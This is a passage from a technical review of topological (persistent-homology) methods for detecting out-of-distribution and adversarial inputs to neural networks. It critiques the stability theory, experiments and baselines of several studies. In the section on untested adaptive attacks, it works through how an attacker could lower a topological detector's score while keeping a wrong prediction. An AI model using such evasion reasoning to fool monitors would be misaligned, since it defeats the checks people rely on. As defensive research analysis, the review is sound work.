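For activation graphs, Lacombe and colleagues turn the limit in terms of edge weights into one in terms of the network's input. They add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and call the largest sum in a layer A. If no input to the layer changes by more than δ, then no output changes by more than A·δ, provided that the activation function doesn't enlarge differences (ReLU doesn't). Applying this layer by layer limits the change in the barcode at any depth to the largest change in any input value multiplied by the constants A of all layers up to that point.

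A neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 already gives A = 10, and over five layers with this constant the product is 100,000. If the pixels change by 0.01, which is less than three of 255 grey levels, the guarantee allows the barcode to change by up to 1,000, so it rules out almost nothing.

Actual changes are usually much smaller than the limit. In the earlier example, neurons 1 and 2 feed neuron a with weights 1 and 0.5 and neuron b with weights −3 and 4, so A is 7. If the activations of neurons 1 and 2 change from 2 and 1 to 1.9 and 1.1, the limit is 0.7, but the H0 deaths move by at most 0.4, from 6, 4 and 2 to 5.7, 4.4 and 1.9. The sum that neuron b computes moves by the full 0.7, from −2 to −1.3, but without an offset, ReLU turns both values into zero, so the next layer receives no change from b.

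The limit applies to the barcodes, but not fully to Topological Uncertainty, the score that Lacombe and colleagues compute from them. The score's reference barcode depends on the predicted class, so the score can jump when an adversarial example switches the prediction, however small the change in the input.

In *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yeh and Yang (2025) extend the result to Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Their score measures how much an input's barcodes vary when the weights are drawn repeatedly from these distributions. They prove that the Wasserstein distance between the score distributions of two groups of inputs is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the groups. The proof assumes bounded inputs, an activation function such as ReLU,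 and approximately normal weight distributions. Because the score is a variance, the layer constants enter the bound more than once, so the bound can be even looser than the one for an ordinary network.

### Why a detector also needs sensitivity

Stability limits how much a score can change, but a detector also needs its score to change enough when something is wrong. A score that is the same for every input satisfies all of these theorems and detects nothing. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a low constant is "not crucial" in their setting because they want the scores to separate inputs.

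Yeh and Yang present stability as the theoretical basis for their test of whether a group of images is out-of-distribution. Stability guarantees that two groups with different score distributions differ, but two groups that differ may still have the same score distribution.

Stability also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. If the constant is small, an attack that changes every pixel by an invisible amount can hardly move the barcode, so the detector is likely to miss it. If the constant is large, the attack may move the barcode a lot, but the attacker can look for a change that makes the model err while the score stays normal. To protect against attack, a theorem would have to guarantee that every change that makes the model err raises the score by some minimum amount. The stability theorems give only upper limits. A lower limit can't hold for every change in the activations, because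 very different activations can have identical barcodes.

### What a barcode leaves out

A Vietoris–Rips complex depends only on the distances between points, as Chazal and colleagues note in their 2013 paper. If every activation in a batch shifts by the same vector, the distances and the barcode stay the same. But the weighted sum in a linear probe changes by the same amount for every input, unless the shift is perpendicular to the probe's direction. A probe could therefore easily detect hidden instructions that pushed all prompts the same way, even though the barcode would not change.

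An analyst can recover some of this information by adding normal inputs to the cloud. For example, a cloud containing the unit square and a copy shifted four units to the right has an H0 bar ending at 3, the smallest distance between the two squares.

Rotating the point cloud also leaves the barcode unchanged. This invariance helps in comparing different models, but a monitor for a single model doesn't need it and loses information about position and direction that may contain most of the signal.

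Point clouds with different shapes can have the same barcode. Three points in a straight line, spaced 1 apart, have two finite H0 bars ending at 1 and no loops. Bending the line into a right angle at the middle point doesn't change the barcode.

The sorted weights of an activation graph's spanning tree don't show which neurons were active. Suppose neuron 1 feeds neuron a with weight 3 and neuron b with weight 1, and neuron 2 feeds a with weight 1 and b with weight 3. If neuron 1 has activation 2 and neuron 2 has activation 1, the tree has weights 6, 3 and 2. Swapping the two activations gives the same tree weights, so the distance between the two barcodes is zero. But a receives 7 and b receives 5 in the first case, and the reverse in the second. If a and b stand for two classes, the network makes opposite predictions for inputs with identical barcodes.

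### Scale that looks like shape

Multiplying all activations by c multiplies every birth, death and lifetime by c, and so also the mean H0 death. If attacked prompts merely have larger activations, their H0 deaths are larger, and their loops appear later and last longer. Fay and colleagues report all three differences as part of a "topological compression" under attack. They also report fewer loops and less evenly distributed lifetimes, which a change of scale can't produce.

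Differences in activation scale could explain the most consistent finding, that the mean H0 death rises under attack in all six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, the mean H1 death is higher for attacked prompts by 0.0006 in layer 1 and by 18.9 in layer 32, which suggests that the distances come from raw activations, whose size tends to grow with depth. The number of loops falls consistently under attack in only four models. In Phi-3 mini the difference in loops reverses in the last layer, and in LLaMA 3 70B it has no consistent direction.

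However, scale is probably not the whole explanation. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, clean clouds have 166 more loops on average than attacked ones, and the neuron clouds still differ after rescaling. One could measure how much shape contributes by comparing the topological classifier with one that uses only the average distance between activations.

The usual remedy is to normalise, for example by dividing all distances in a cloud by the largest one. This removes changes of scale, including those that are themselves the anomaly. Activations keep growing as Hein and colleagues scale up their images, and normalising each cloud would hide that growth.

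Normalisation can reverse a signal. The outlier at (4,0) raised the unit square's mean H0 death by half. After division by the largest pairwise distance (√2 for the square, √17 with the outlier), the outlier instead lowers the mean from 0.71 to 0.36.

Ballester and colleagues describe another option for graphs, which is to replace each edge weight by its rank so that only the order of the edges matters. Rescaling all the weights then leaves the barcode unchanged, but the barcode is no longer stable with respect to the weights. If a thousand edges have almost equal weights, a tiny change in one weight can move that edge from first place to last.

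Rescaling live activations by factors computed once from normal data keeps changes of scale detectable, but leaves them mixed with changes of shape. To distinguish the two, an analyst can normalise each cloud before computing its barcode and track its scale separately, which takes very little computation.

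## Experiments that score one image at a time

Only experiments can show whether an abnormal input changes the barcode enough to be detected. The strictest experiments score each input separately. A monitor that does this can block the input that triggered the alarm, which a batch test can't do. For images, researchers have mostly used the activation graph, some to detect images from an unfamiliar source and others to detect adversarial examples.

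### Topological Uncertainty, step by step

Topological Uncertainty, the score that Lacombe and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires a trained network and its training inputs but no examples of anomalies. The analyst first prepares reference values:

1. Run each training input through the network and build an activation graph for each pair of neighbouring layers, with edge weights |W(i,j)·x(i)|.
2. Find a maximum spanning tree of each graph, which connects all the neurons with the largest possible total weight. Sort its N edge weights from largest to smallest.
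3. Group the training inputs by the class that the network predicts for them. Within each group, and for each pair of layers, average the largest weights, then the second largest, and so on. Call these averages v₁ to v_N.

To score a new input, the analyst computes its own sorted tree weights w₁ to w_N, looks up the averages for its predicted class, and calculates a distance for each pair of layers:

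distance = √( (1/N) · Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)² )

The Topological Uncertainty is the mean of these distances over all pairs of layers.

In the earlier example with two neurons in each layer, the input with activations 2 and 1 had the tree weights 6, 4 and 2. Suppose the averages for its predicted class are 8, 3 and 2. The differences are 2, 1 and 0. The mean of their squares is 5/3, so the distance is √(5/3), about 1.29.

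Dividing by N stops a wide layer from dominating the score because it has many neurons. A layer with large edge weights can still dominate, because nothing rescales the weights. The distance also grows in both directions, so an input scores high if it activates the network either unusually weakly or unusually strongly.

Lacombe and colleagues originally define the distance to the nearest training input with the same predicted class, then switch to the class average to avoid storing a tree for every training input. An average can hide variety within a class, however. If half of a class has tree weights 10, 3 and 2 and the other half has 6, 3 and 2, the average is 8, 3 and 2. An anomaly with those weights scores zero, while every normal input scores about 1.15.

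### Results on molecules and photographs

The best results come from two small collections of molecules, MUTAG (188 molecules) and COX2 (467). Lacombe and colleagues described each molecule by 40 numbers and trained a separate network on each collection, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. They tested each network on the other collection and on 100 random graphs with similar numbers of nodes and edges. Topological Uncertainty had an AUC between 99.8% and 100% and an FPR95 of 0 in all four tests.

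For photographs, they trained a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial on CIFAR-10, which contains colour images, 32 pixels wide, of ten kinds of object such as aeroplanes and horses. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers photographed in the street (SVHN), patches of texture, and two kinds of random noise. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is 100 minus the confidence AUC.

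| Unfamiliar images | Topological Uncertainty: AUC | Topological Uncertainty: FPR95 | Confidence: AUC | Confidence reversed: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7 | 25.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 72.8 |
| Clothing | 86.4 | 65.6 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| Uniform noise | 80.2 | 59.1 | 31.8 | 68.2 |
| House numbers | 65.8 | 83.6 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| Textures | 57.3 | 90.3 | 32.6 | 67.4 |

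The score works best on the digits and clothing, the images that look least like colour photographs. They are grey shapes on black, and Lacombe and colleagues added a black border to fit them to the network. A mostly black image sends weak signals into the network, so its edge weights could be unusual whatever it depicts. Average brightness might identify such images too, but the researchers compared Topological Uncertainty only with softmax confidence. The score did much worse on house numbers and textures, which are also colour photographs, and was close to chance on textures.

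These figures may also be somewhat optimistic. The normal scores seem to come from the training inputs, which were also used to compute the reference averages. New normal inputs would probably lie a little farther from those averages and raise more false alarms. The risk is greatest for the molecule collections because they are so small.

Lacombe and colleagues also tested how the score responds to gradual damage. They inverted up to 500 of the 784 pixels in each of 1,000 handwritten digits. As the damage increased, Topological Uncertainty rose and the network's accuracy fell, while its confidence stayed close to 100%. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence fell along with accuracy, so this simpler signal would have been enough to detect the damage.

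Another experiment used the score to choose a network for unlabelled data. Forty-five networks, each trained on a different pair of digits, received 200 images of two unknown digits. The five networks with the lowest average Topological Uncertainty were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. On images of clothing, the differences were 12.6 points for Topological Uncertainty and 4.7 for confidence. A perfect criterion would give about 50 points, so both scores are weak guides, although the topological one is better.

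### How good was the comparison with confidence?

Confidence had an AUC of 27.6% on house numbers, far below chance, because the network was usually more confident about house numbers than about the photographs it had learned to classify. A detector that flagged the most confident predictions would have had an AUC of 72.4%, higher than the 65.8% of Topological Uncertainty. This reversed score would also have had a higher AUC than Topological Uncertainty on textures (67.4% against 57.3%), but a lower one on both kinds of noise.

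An operator without examples of the anomalies would have had no reason to reverse the score, since the reversed score does worse than chance on digits and clothing. But the reversed figures show that the output held more information about house numbers and textures than the topological score extracted from the whole network.

In three of the four molecule tests, confidence had an AUC below 2%, which becomes more than 98% when the score is reversed. The network's output therefore separated the anomalies almost as well as the spanning trees did. Topological Uncertainty had an advantage because it flagged any departure from the average, whereas the confidence baseline flagged only low values. A fairer baseline would measure how far an input's confidence is from the average for its class, but Lacombe and colleagues don't report one.

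Confidence usually performs better than this. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 96% for it on small colour photographs, which suggests that the tutorial network's confidence was an unusually weak baseline, although the networks and test images differ.

Some of the baseline figures can't be correct. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, Lacombe and colleagues report that confidence had an FPR95 of 0 and an AUC of 64%. An FPR95 of 0 means that some threshold catches 95% of the anomalies without a single false alarm. At least 95% of the anomalies then outrank every normal input, so the AUC must be at least 95%. More generally, a share 1 − FPR95 of the normal inputs lies below the threshold and 95% of the anomalies lie above it, so

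AUC ≥ 0.95 · (1 − FPR95)

Two results for the COX2 network also break this rule. An FPR95 of 91.2% requires an AUC of at least 8.4%, but the reported AUCs are 1.4% and 1.1%. The figures for Topological Uncertainty all satisfy the rule, including an FPR95 of 5% and an AUC of 98% on clothing, so the errors affect the size of its advantage more than its own results.

The nearest-neighbour score averaged an AUC of 87.9% in the test by Krumpl and colleagues, which better reflects what current methods achieve, but Lacombe and colleagues used a much smaller network and different images. A direct comparison would require running Topological Uncertainty on the same ResNet-50, despite its skip connections. So far, the evidence shows only that Topological Uncertainty can beat a poor confidence baseline, not that it can compete with good detectors.

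### Adversarial images and the strongest connections

Adversarial images are harder to detect than images from another source because they look almost identical to normal ones. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, tried to detect them with a single activation graph of the whole network. Their classifier had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers and recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy.

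They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a class picked by the attacker. The setting κ controls how far that class's raw score must exceed the others. They altered each of 50 digits nine times, once for every wrong class, at both κ = 0 and κ = 20. This gave 450 adversarial images per setting, and the changes at κ = 20 were about twice as large.

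To reduce the computation, Gebhart and Schrater kept only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They computed the H0 features and kept the connected components with a lifetime above a threshold λ. These components form a subgraph that should contain the most important routes through the network for that image.

Their best detector counts the edges in this subgraph. It flags an image if the count exceeds the median plus the 90th percentile of the counts for normal training images. With κ = 0 and λ = 0.1, it classified 96.9% of 900 test images correctly, missing 10 of the 450 adversarial images and flagging 18 of the 450 normal ones. With κ = 20 and the 95th percentile instead of the 90th, it classified 98.4% correctly and missed no adversarial images.

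The result depends heavily on λ. When Gebhart and Schrater lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05 with κ = 0, accuracy fell to 81.6%, and the detector missed 158 adversarial images instead of 10. They note that the difference in edge counts appears only near λ = 0.1 for this network. They also compared values of λ on the same images they used for the reported results, so 96.9% is the best of several attempts. A different network would probably need a different value, and finding it might require examples of the attack.

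Another of their detectors compares the neurons in an image's subgraph with those that typically appear for each digit, and flags the image if the best match differs from the network's prediction. With κ = 0, this method reached at most 86.4% accuracy and flagged 102 of the 450 normal images. Edge counting was simpler and more accurate, which suggests that the amount of strong activity was more useful than which neurons were active.

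In 2019, Gebhart and colleagues extended the work to five combinations of network and data: two four-layer networks, each trained separately on digits and on clothing, and a version of the larger network AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. They again used the Carlini–Wagner attack and added projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the network's error.

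They trained a classifier on the subgraphs of normal images and tested whether it could recover the true class of adversarial ones. In four tests on images of digits and clothing, it did so for 70.3% to 83.4% of the adversarial images, all of which the network had misclassified. The attack had changed the output but left much of the original pattern in place. They report no detection rate.

A detector could flag every image on which the subgraph classifier and the network disagree. For the digit network with ReLU units, it would catch at least the 70.3% of adversarial images whose true class the classifier recovered. But the classifier was right on only 89.3% of normal digits and the network on 97.6%, so the detector would also falsely flag at least about 8% of normal images.

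Gebhart and colleagues also found that most adversarial images produced more edges than their originals did, with shares of 80% for AlexNet and between 89% and 100% for the smaller networks. These percentages come from comparing each adversarial image with its own original, which a monitor doesn't have. An altered image could produce more edges than its original and still have a normal edge count for its class.

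### Adversarial images and the least-trained connections

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, looked for the signal in almost the opposite place. They suspected that normal images mainly use a small set of well-trained connections, while adversarial images also use connections that training has barely improved. For each connection they calculated how much the size of its weight had grown during training:

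growth = |final weight| − |initial weight|

They kept only the connections that grew least, between 2.5% and 30% of those in the chosen layers, and computed the H0 persistence diagram of what remained. To compare diagrams, they projected the dots onto 50 lines and compared their positions along each line. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, then scored each image. In the main experiments, they trained it only on clean images.

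The tests covered small networks for digits and clothing, and larger ResNets for house numbers and CIFAR-10. The attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions. Goibert and colleagues compared their method with two established detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an activation vector lies from a class average, adjusting for how activations normally vary together. The LID detector estimates local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary around a point.

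On PGD attacks that changed no pixel of a house-number image by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the topological detector had an AUC of 87.3%. LID had 77.6%, and the Mahalanobis detector apparently had 71.2%, though its row in the published table lacks a label. When the detectors could also learn from adversarial examples, the AUCs rose to 88.4%, 83.5% and 77.2%, so the topological method depended least on having seen the attack. It also had the highest AUC in the other main tests, except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar.

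Goibert and colleagues tested a control without topology by giving the edge weights of the same connections directly to the support vector machine. This simple detector was competitive with LID and the Mahalanobis detector on the two small networks but did less well on the ResNets, so the persistence diagram seems to have helped on larger networks. However, they chose the share of connections to suit the topological detector and used the same share for the control, which may have put the control at a disadvantage.

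In a further test, a detector that used only the number of dots in each diagram matched the full method in the two simplest settings, though not on CIFAR-10. This makes the role of detailed topology less clear. As with Gebhart and Schrater's edge count, a single count could account for most of the detector's performance on an easy task.

Some direct evidence supports the explanation based on poorly trained connections. On CIFAR-10, the detector worked better with the least-trained connections than with the well-trained ones. It also worked about as well on networks trained with adversarial examples, while LID and the Mahalanobis detector got worse. But Gebhart and Schrater had detected adversarial digits using the strongest edges, so the signal is probably not confined to the least-trained connections.

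The method nearly failed on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes instead of ten. Goibert and colleagues used a ready-made network whose initial weights they didn't have, so they selected the connections with the smallest final weights. They also adjusted the detector's settings to each attack, which an operator who doesn't know the attack can't do. The topological detector still did better than LID against PGD, but neither could reliably distinguish clean images from those made by the Carlini–Wagner or Boundary attacks.

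### Nobody attacked the detectors themselves

All three studies of adversarial images used attacks designed only to fool the classifier. None used an adaptive attack, which would also try to keep the detector's score normal. Goibert and colleagues call PGD and Carlini–Wagner "white-box" attacks because the attacker knows the classifier's weights. They also tried attacks made on a different copy of the network, which require less knowledge.

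Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they "cannot envision a white-box attack" that would seriously weaken their method, because it uses the whole network instead of only its output. Yet they cite a 2017 study in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten earlier detectors, and they acknowledge that such methods are especially fragile when the attacker knows about them. Using the whole network may make an attack harder, but an attacker who knows the weights can compute the activations of every layer.

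Such an attack could work on Topological Uncertainty. In the two-by-two example, activations of 2 and 1 gave tree weights of 6, 4 and 2 and a distance of 1.29. If an attacker changes the activations to 2.67 and 0.75, the tree weights become 8, 3 and 2.67, and the distance falls to 0.38. Neuron a still receives a larger sum than neuron b, so the prediction doesn't change. A real attacker controls the pixels, not the activations, and has to lower the distance across many layers at once. But small changes usually leave the same edges in the spanning tree, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the score and use that in the search.

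*Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a small change in each image's representation affects a score derived from persistent homology. The calculation is meant to detect attacks, but an attacker could use the same software to lower the score. No one has tested whether an adaptive attack on these activation-graph detectors would succeed with changes too small to see.

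### Recent work on images and image–text models

Two studies from 2025 compute a topological quantity for each image but use it to judge groups of images. Yeh and Yang compute their Bayesian score by drawing the network's weights 30 times per image and taking the variance of the sorted tree weights. A high score means plausible versions of the network respond to the image differently.

To decide whether a set of images is unfamiliar, a permutation test compares its scores with those of normal images. The test shuffles the two sets together many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. Separate networks with two hidden layers were trained on house numbers, digits and clothing, with all images in grey and 28 pixels wide. In the paper's table, all nine comparisons with unfamiliar images have p-values below 0.05. The text says the test failed to detect CIFAR-10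 images with the house-number network, but the table gives a p-value of 0.026 for that comparison. The clothing network came close to a false alarm on normal clothing images, with a p-value of 0.053.

These p-values apply only to groups. Yeh and Yang report no AUC for single images, so their results can't show whether the Bayesian version improves on the original score.

Vu and colleagues study CLIP and BLIP, models that convert images and texts into points in a shared space. A matching image and caption should lie close together, so the models can classify an image by finding the nearest class description. An attack moves the image towards the wrong description. Vu and colleagues compute one barcode for a cloud of images and another for the texts, then compare their total persistence.

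They gradually replaced clean images with adversarial ones, using eight versions of CLIP and BLIP and five attacks. The difference in total persistence rose steadily in 58 of the 65 combinations of model, data set and attack in their main table. They suggest that attacks push an image just far enough to change its label, but not into the tight cluster of images that truly have that label. These scattered points make the minimum spanning tree longer.

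Their other measure, which compares the two persistence diagrams at a chosen scale, was less consistent. For CLIP, it mostly rose as the share of adversarial images increased on CIFAR-10 but fell on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An alarm set for high values based on CIFAR-10 would have missed the change on ImageNet. Softmax confidence had the same problem in Lacombe and colleagues' experiments.

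Vu and colleagues give each image a value by calculating how the overall difference would change if that image's point moved slightly. When they compared each of 500 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 held-out images, the values for clean and adversarial images had visibly different distributions. Computing a new barcode for every image takes too long, so in practice they process the whole batch together, which makes each image's value depend partly on the other images in the batch. They use the values in a statistical test of whether the batch as a whole contains adversarial images.

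Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the team ran its experiments, called the results "unequivocal" and described the method as a more reliable shield against threats. That description suits a test for detecting an attack somewhere in a batch better than it suits a filter for rejecting individual images.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) scores images individually without using topology. It uses CLIP to check images aimed at other classifiers by measuring how similar each image is to selected text prompts. It needs neither the attacked classifier's activations nor training on examples of the attack. Similarity to the selected prompts clearly separates clean from adversarial images under most attacks. The hardest attacks to detect were Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which both look for a minimal change. Carlini–Wagner was also one of the two attacks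 that the topological detector of Goibert and colleagues could hardly detect on CIFAR-100.

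## Experiments that compare batches of images

The activation graph describes one image at a time. Other experiments treat each image as a point and study the shape of a cloud of many images. These experiments are based on the idea that a trained network places familiar images in compact groups but leaves unfamiliar ones scattered, because it has not learned to group them.

### Do trained layers simplify a class?

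In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) proposed that a well-trained classifier turns each class into one connected piece without holes, however complicated its original shape, so that the Betti number β₀ falls to 1 and all the others fall to 0.

To test this, they made three data sets whose shapes they knew in advance. In the simplest, one class fills nine separate disks and the other fills the area around them. The second consists of nine pairs of interlocking rings, and the third of nine sets of nested spheres. For each network design, they trained at least 30 networks with four to ten layers until each network classified every training point correctly. Then they counted the pieces and holes in a class after each layer.

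Layers stretch and shrink the data, so the same Euclidean threshold would mean different things at different depths. Naitzat and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours (14 of them for the disks) and defined the distance between two points as the fewest links that connect them. Enlarging the whole cloud doesn't change this distance. They chose the number of neighbours and the threshold so that the counts were correct for the original data, and kept both fixed for all layers.

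The counts nearly always fell to their lowest possible values. They fell fastest in networks with ReLU units and more slowly with tanh, an S-shaped function. ReLU can merge separate pieces because it turns every negative number into zero, while tanh can't in exact arithmetic because it never gives two different numbers the same value.

For a test on real images, Naitzat and colleagues trained ten-layer networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits. At the smallest of three thresholds, the total number of pieces, loops and cavities in the set of zeros fell from 525 in the input to 1 by the sixth layer with ReLU. With tanh, it was still 9 after the tenth layer. At the largest threshold, the total was already 1 in the input, so evidence of simplification depends on the threshold. Smaller tests on data about pulsars, banknotes and faulty motors gave similar results.

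However, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) found in *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance* that complexity often increases with training and doesn't decrease at every layer. Ballester and colleagues explain that Wheeler and colleagues measured complexity by the overall size of the persistence landscape, while Naitzat and colleagues counted holes. A landscape also grows when the distances between points grow, so a layer that only enlarges the point cloud can seem to make it more complex.

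The falling counts may not represent a change in topology. Two disks count as one piece when a point in one has a point in the other among its 14 nearest neighbours, even if the network keeps the disks apart. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiments with a method that doesn't use distances between activations. It finds points to which the network gives exactly the same activations, glues them together in the input space, and counts the holes that remain. The original method again showed a rapid fall, but the new counts fell much more gradually. Some of the difference may come from missed mergers, because the new method checks only regions of the input space that contain data. Even so, the result suggests that early layers mostly move the pieces closer together and that the pieces merge later.

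Squeezing may be enough for anomaly detection, because a detector based on distances can use the closeness of familiar images whether or not the network has merged them. But the detector needs a layer where the squeezing has already happened, and the right layer depends on the type of network. In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks that repeatedly adjust their activations until they settle, and that can also run backwards to reconstruct an input. On the nine disks, these networks reduced the number of pieces an average of 3.6 layers later than ordinary networks of the same size. Wider networks also tended to reduce it later than narrower ones.

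### The Sandia experiment

Naitzat and colleagues thought standard collections of colour photographs would take too much computation to analyse in this way. Five years later, Datta and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories analysed them using small batches and faster software. They also asked whether a network simplifies OOD images as much as familiar ones.

The reasoning starts from the claim that a well-trained network gives familiar images a simple shape. If this is always true, a batch without a simple shape must contain at least one unfamiliar image. But unfamiliar images could also have a simple shape. For example, a network could map pictures of foxes into the compact group it has learned for dogs. Only an experiment can show how often this happens.

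Datta and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet18, an image classifier with skip connections. They trained one on the handwritten digits of MNIST and took its OOD images from EMNIST, a related collection that also includes letters. They trained the other on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and took its OOD images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. CIFAR-100 images are also small colour photographs, so telling them from CIFAR-10 images is harder than telling photographs from black-and-white digits.

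The researchers represented each image by its 512 activations in the layer just before the output and measured the Euclidean distance between images. They drew a random batch of images from one source, computed its H0 and H1 barcodes, and recorded the mean and maximum lifetimes. They repeated this 50,000 times for each source, with batch sizes from 25 to 150. The table shows the 95% intervals for the mean H0 lifetime in batches of 150.

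| Images | Network trained on MNIST | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.000–1.118 | 1.452–1.586 |
| Test images from the same source | 0.996–1.113 | 1.529–1.719 |
| OOD images | 1.303–1.460 | 2.272–2.460 |

The intervals show how much the value varies between batches. For CIFAR-10, the midpoint of the OOD interval is 46% higher than that of the test interval. If the values follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.05 in both groups, so a threshold of 2.0 would lie more than seven standard deviations from either average. That threshold would separate practically all batches of CIFAR-100 images from batches of normal test images.

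The threshold shouldn't come from training images alone. If an operator set it at 1.586, the upper end of the training interval, only 2.5% of training batches would exceed it, but about 78% of batches of normal test images would too, on the same bell-curve assumption. The network packs the CIFAR-10 images it trained on more tightly than new images of the same kind. For the simpler MNIST digits, the training and test intervals are almost identical.

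The other statistics were much less useful. The maximum H0 lifetimes for training and OOD images overlapped, and in the MNIST experiment they were typically larger for the training images. Datta and colleagues suggest that the training data contain a few extreme outliers. Successful training could also explain the larger maximums. If a batch has 15 images from each of ten well-separated classes, its minimum spanning tree has 140 short edges within classes and nine long ones between them. Good training should reduce the mean, which mostly reflects how compact the classes are, but may increase the maximum, which reflects the widest gap the tree crosses.

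The loops were short-lived for all sources, and their lifetimes also overlapped, so the whole signal lies in the average length of the tree's edges. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, similarly adds up the H0 lifetimes to measure how tightly a class is clustered. This total is the length of the minimum spanning tree, so it depends directly on distances, although the paper describes it as purely topological.

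### What the Sandia experiment leaves open

Datta and colleagues describe only a "potential OOD detection pipeline". They don't choose a threshold and test it on new batches, and they report no AUC or false alarm rate. The 50,000 repetitions make the intervals precise, but they all reuse the same images and one trained network per data set, so they don't measure how much the result would change with another network or another source of OOD images. Datta and colleagues call for tests on more networks and more sources of OOD images.

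Nor do they compare the topological statistic with a simpler one. Near-perfect separation is much easier to reach for batches than for single images. If a score for single images follows bell curves of equal width and the images are independent, then

AUC for batches of n = Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(AUC for single images))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A score with an AUC of only 60% for single images reaches 99.9% for batches of 150. Average softmax confidence might therefore separate these batches just as well, and so might the average distance between all pairs of images. Both take less work to interpret than a barcode.

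The number of images per class could also explain part of the difference. A batch of 150 CIFAR-10 images contains about 15 per class, so most images have several neighbours of the same class. A batch from CIFAR-100 contains only one or two per class, so even a network that grouped the new classes perfectly would leave most images far from their nearest neighbour. Batches drawn from only ten of the CIFAR-100 classes would show how much this matters, but Datta and colleagues don't report such a test.

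Finally, every batch was either entirely normal or entirely OOD. Real traffic is more likely to mix a few unfamiliar images with many normal ones, which changes the mean much less. Vu and colleagues varied the share of abnormal images in their batches, but they studied adversarial images in models that combine images and text.

When every image in a batch is unfamiliar, the mean H0 lifetime measures how far the images lie from one another, but when one unfamiliar image joins a normal batch, its distance from the normal images matters. Batches from a single source can't show that distance, since an unfamiliar image could be far from other unfamiliar images and still be close to a normal one.

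### Predictive topological uncertainty

Yeh and Yang also judge groups of images, but they start from a score for each image instead of a cloud. They draw a Bayesian network's weights 30 times and, for each pair of neighbouring layers, compute the variance of the image's sorted tree weights across the draws. The average of these variances over all the pairs is the image's score, which they call predictive topological uncertainty. Suppose two draws give the tree weights 6, 4, 2 and 8, 4, 2 for one pair of layers. The average list is 7, 4, 2, and each draw has a squared distance of 1 from it, so the variance is 1.

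Their permutation test measures the difference between two groups of scores by the Wasserstein distance, which for groups of equal size means sorting both sets and comparing them in order. The p-value is the share of random splits whose distance is at least as large as the original one. If both groups come from the same source, the original split is just another random split, and a very small p-value is unlikely. Yeh and Yang treat a group as OOD if the p-value is below 0.05. Their three networks gave these p-values:

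| Network trained on | House numbers (SVHN) | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.976 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Digits | 0.001 | 0.946 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Clothing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

In the text, Yeh and Yang nevertheless count CIFAR-10 as a miss for the house-number network. They attribute it to the network's poor accuracy of 70.4%, which they think left too few neurons active. Either the p-value of 0.026 or this explanation must be wrong, and the paper doesn't show which.

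The result is weak even if the number is right. Nine comparisons with a limit of 0.05 give nine chances of a false positive. A common correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.006. Seven of the comparisons meet this stricter limit, but CIFAR-10 and clothing with the house-number network do not.

The clothing network's p-value of 0.053 on its own kind of images could easily be chance. When there is no real difference, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at least one of three would be this low about 15% of the time. With a limit of 0.05, a monitor that tested one normal batch every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day on average.

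The setting is also much simpler than in the Sandia experiment. The networks have hidden layers of only 64 and 16 neurons, the images are small and greyscale, and average brightness might again separate many of the groups. Yeh and Yang mention existing statistical tests for comparing two groups of data, but their experiments don't include one as a baseline.

Another of their experiments has the same problem. They added random noise to clothing images and gradually raised the noise's average value, which made the whole image brighter. The test detected the change more often as the average rose, but a test that only averaged the pixels would have done the same.

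Yeh and Yang then trained new networks on slightly noisy images, and the test detected the same change less often. They count this as a success because the network had become less sensitive to superficial disturbances. The lower sensitivity could also be an advantage for a monitor if the network still classifies the brighter images correctly, but otherwise it hides a problem. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the detection rate with the network's accuracy on the same images.

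### What a batch result says about one image

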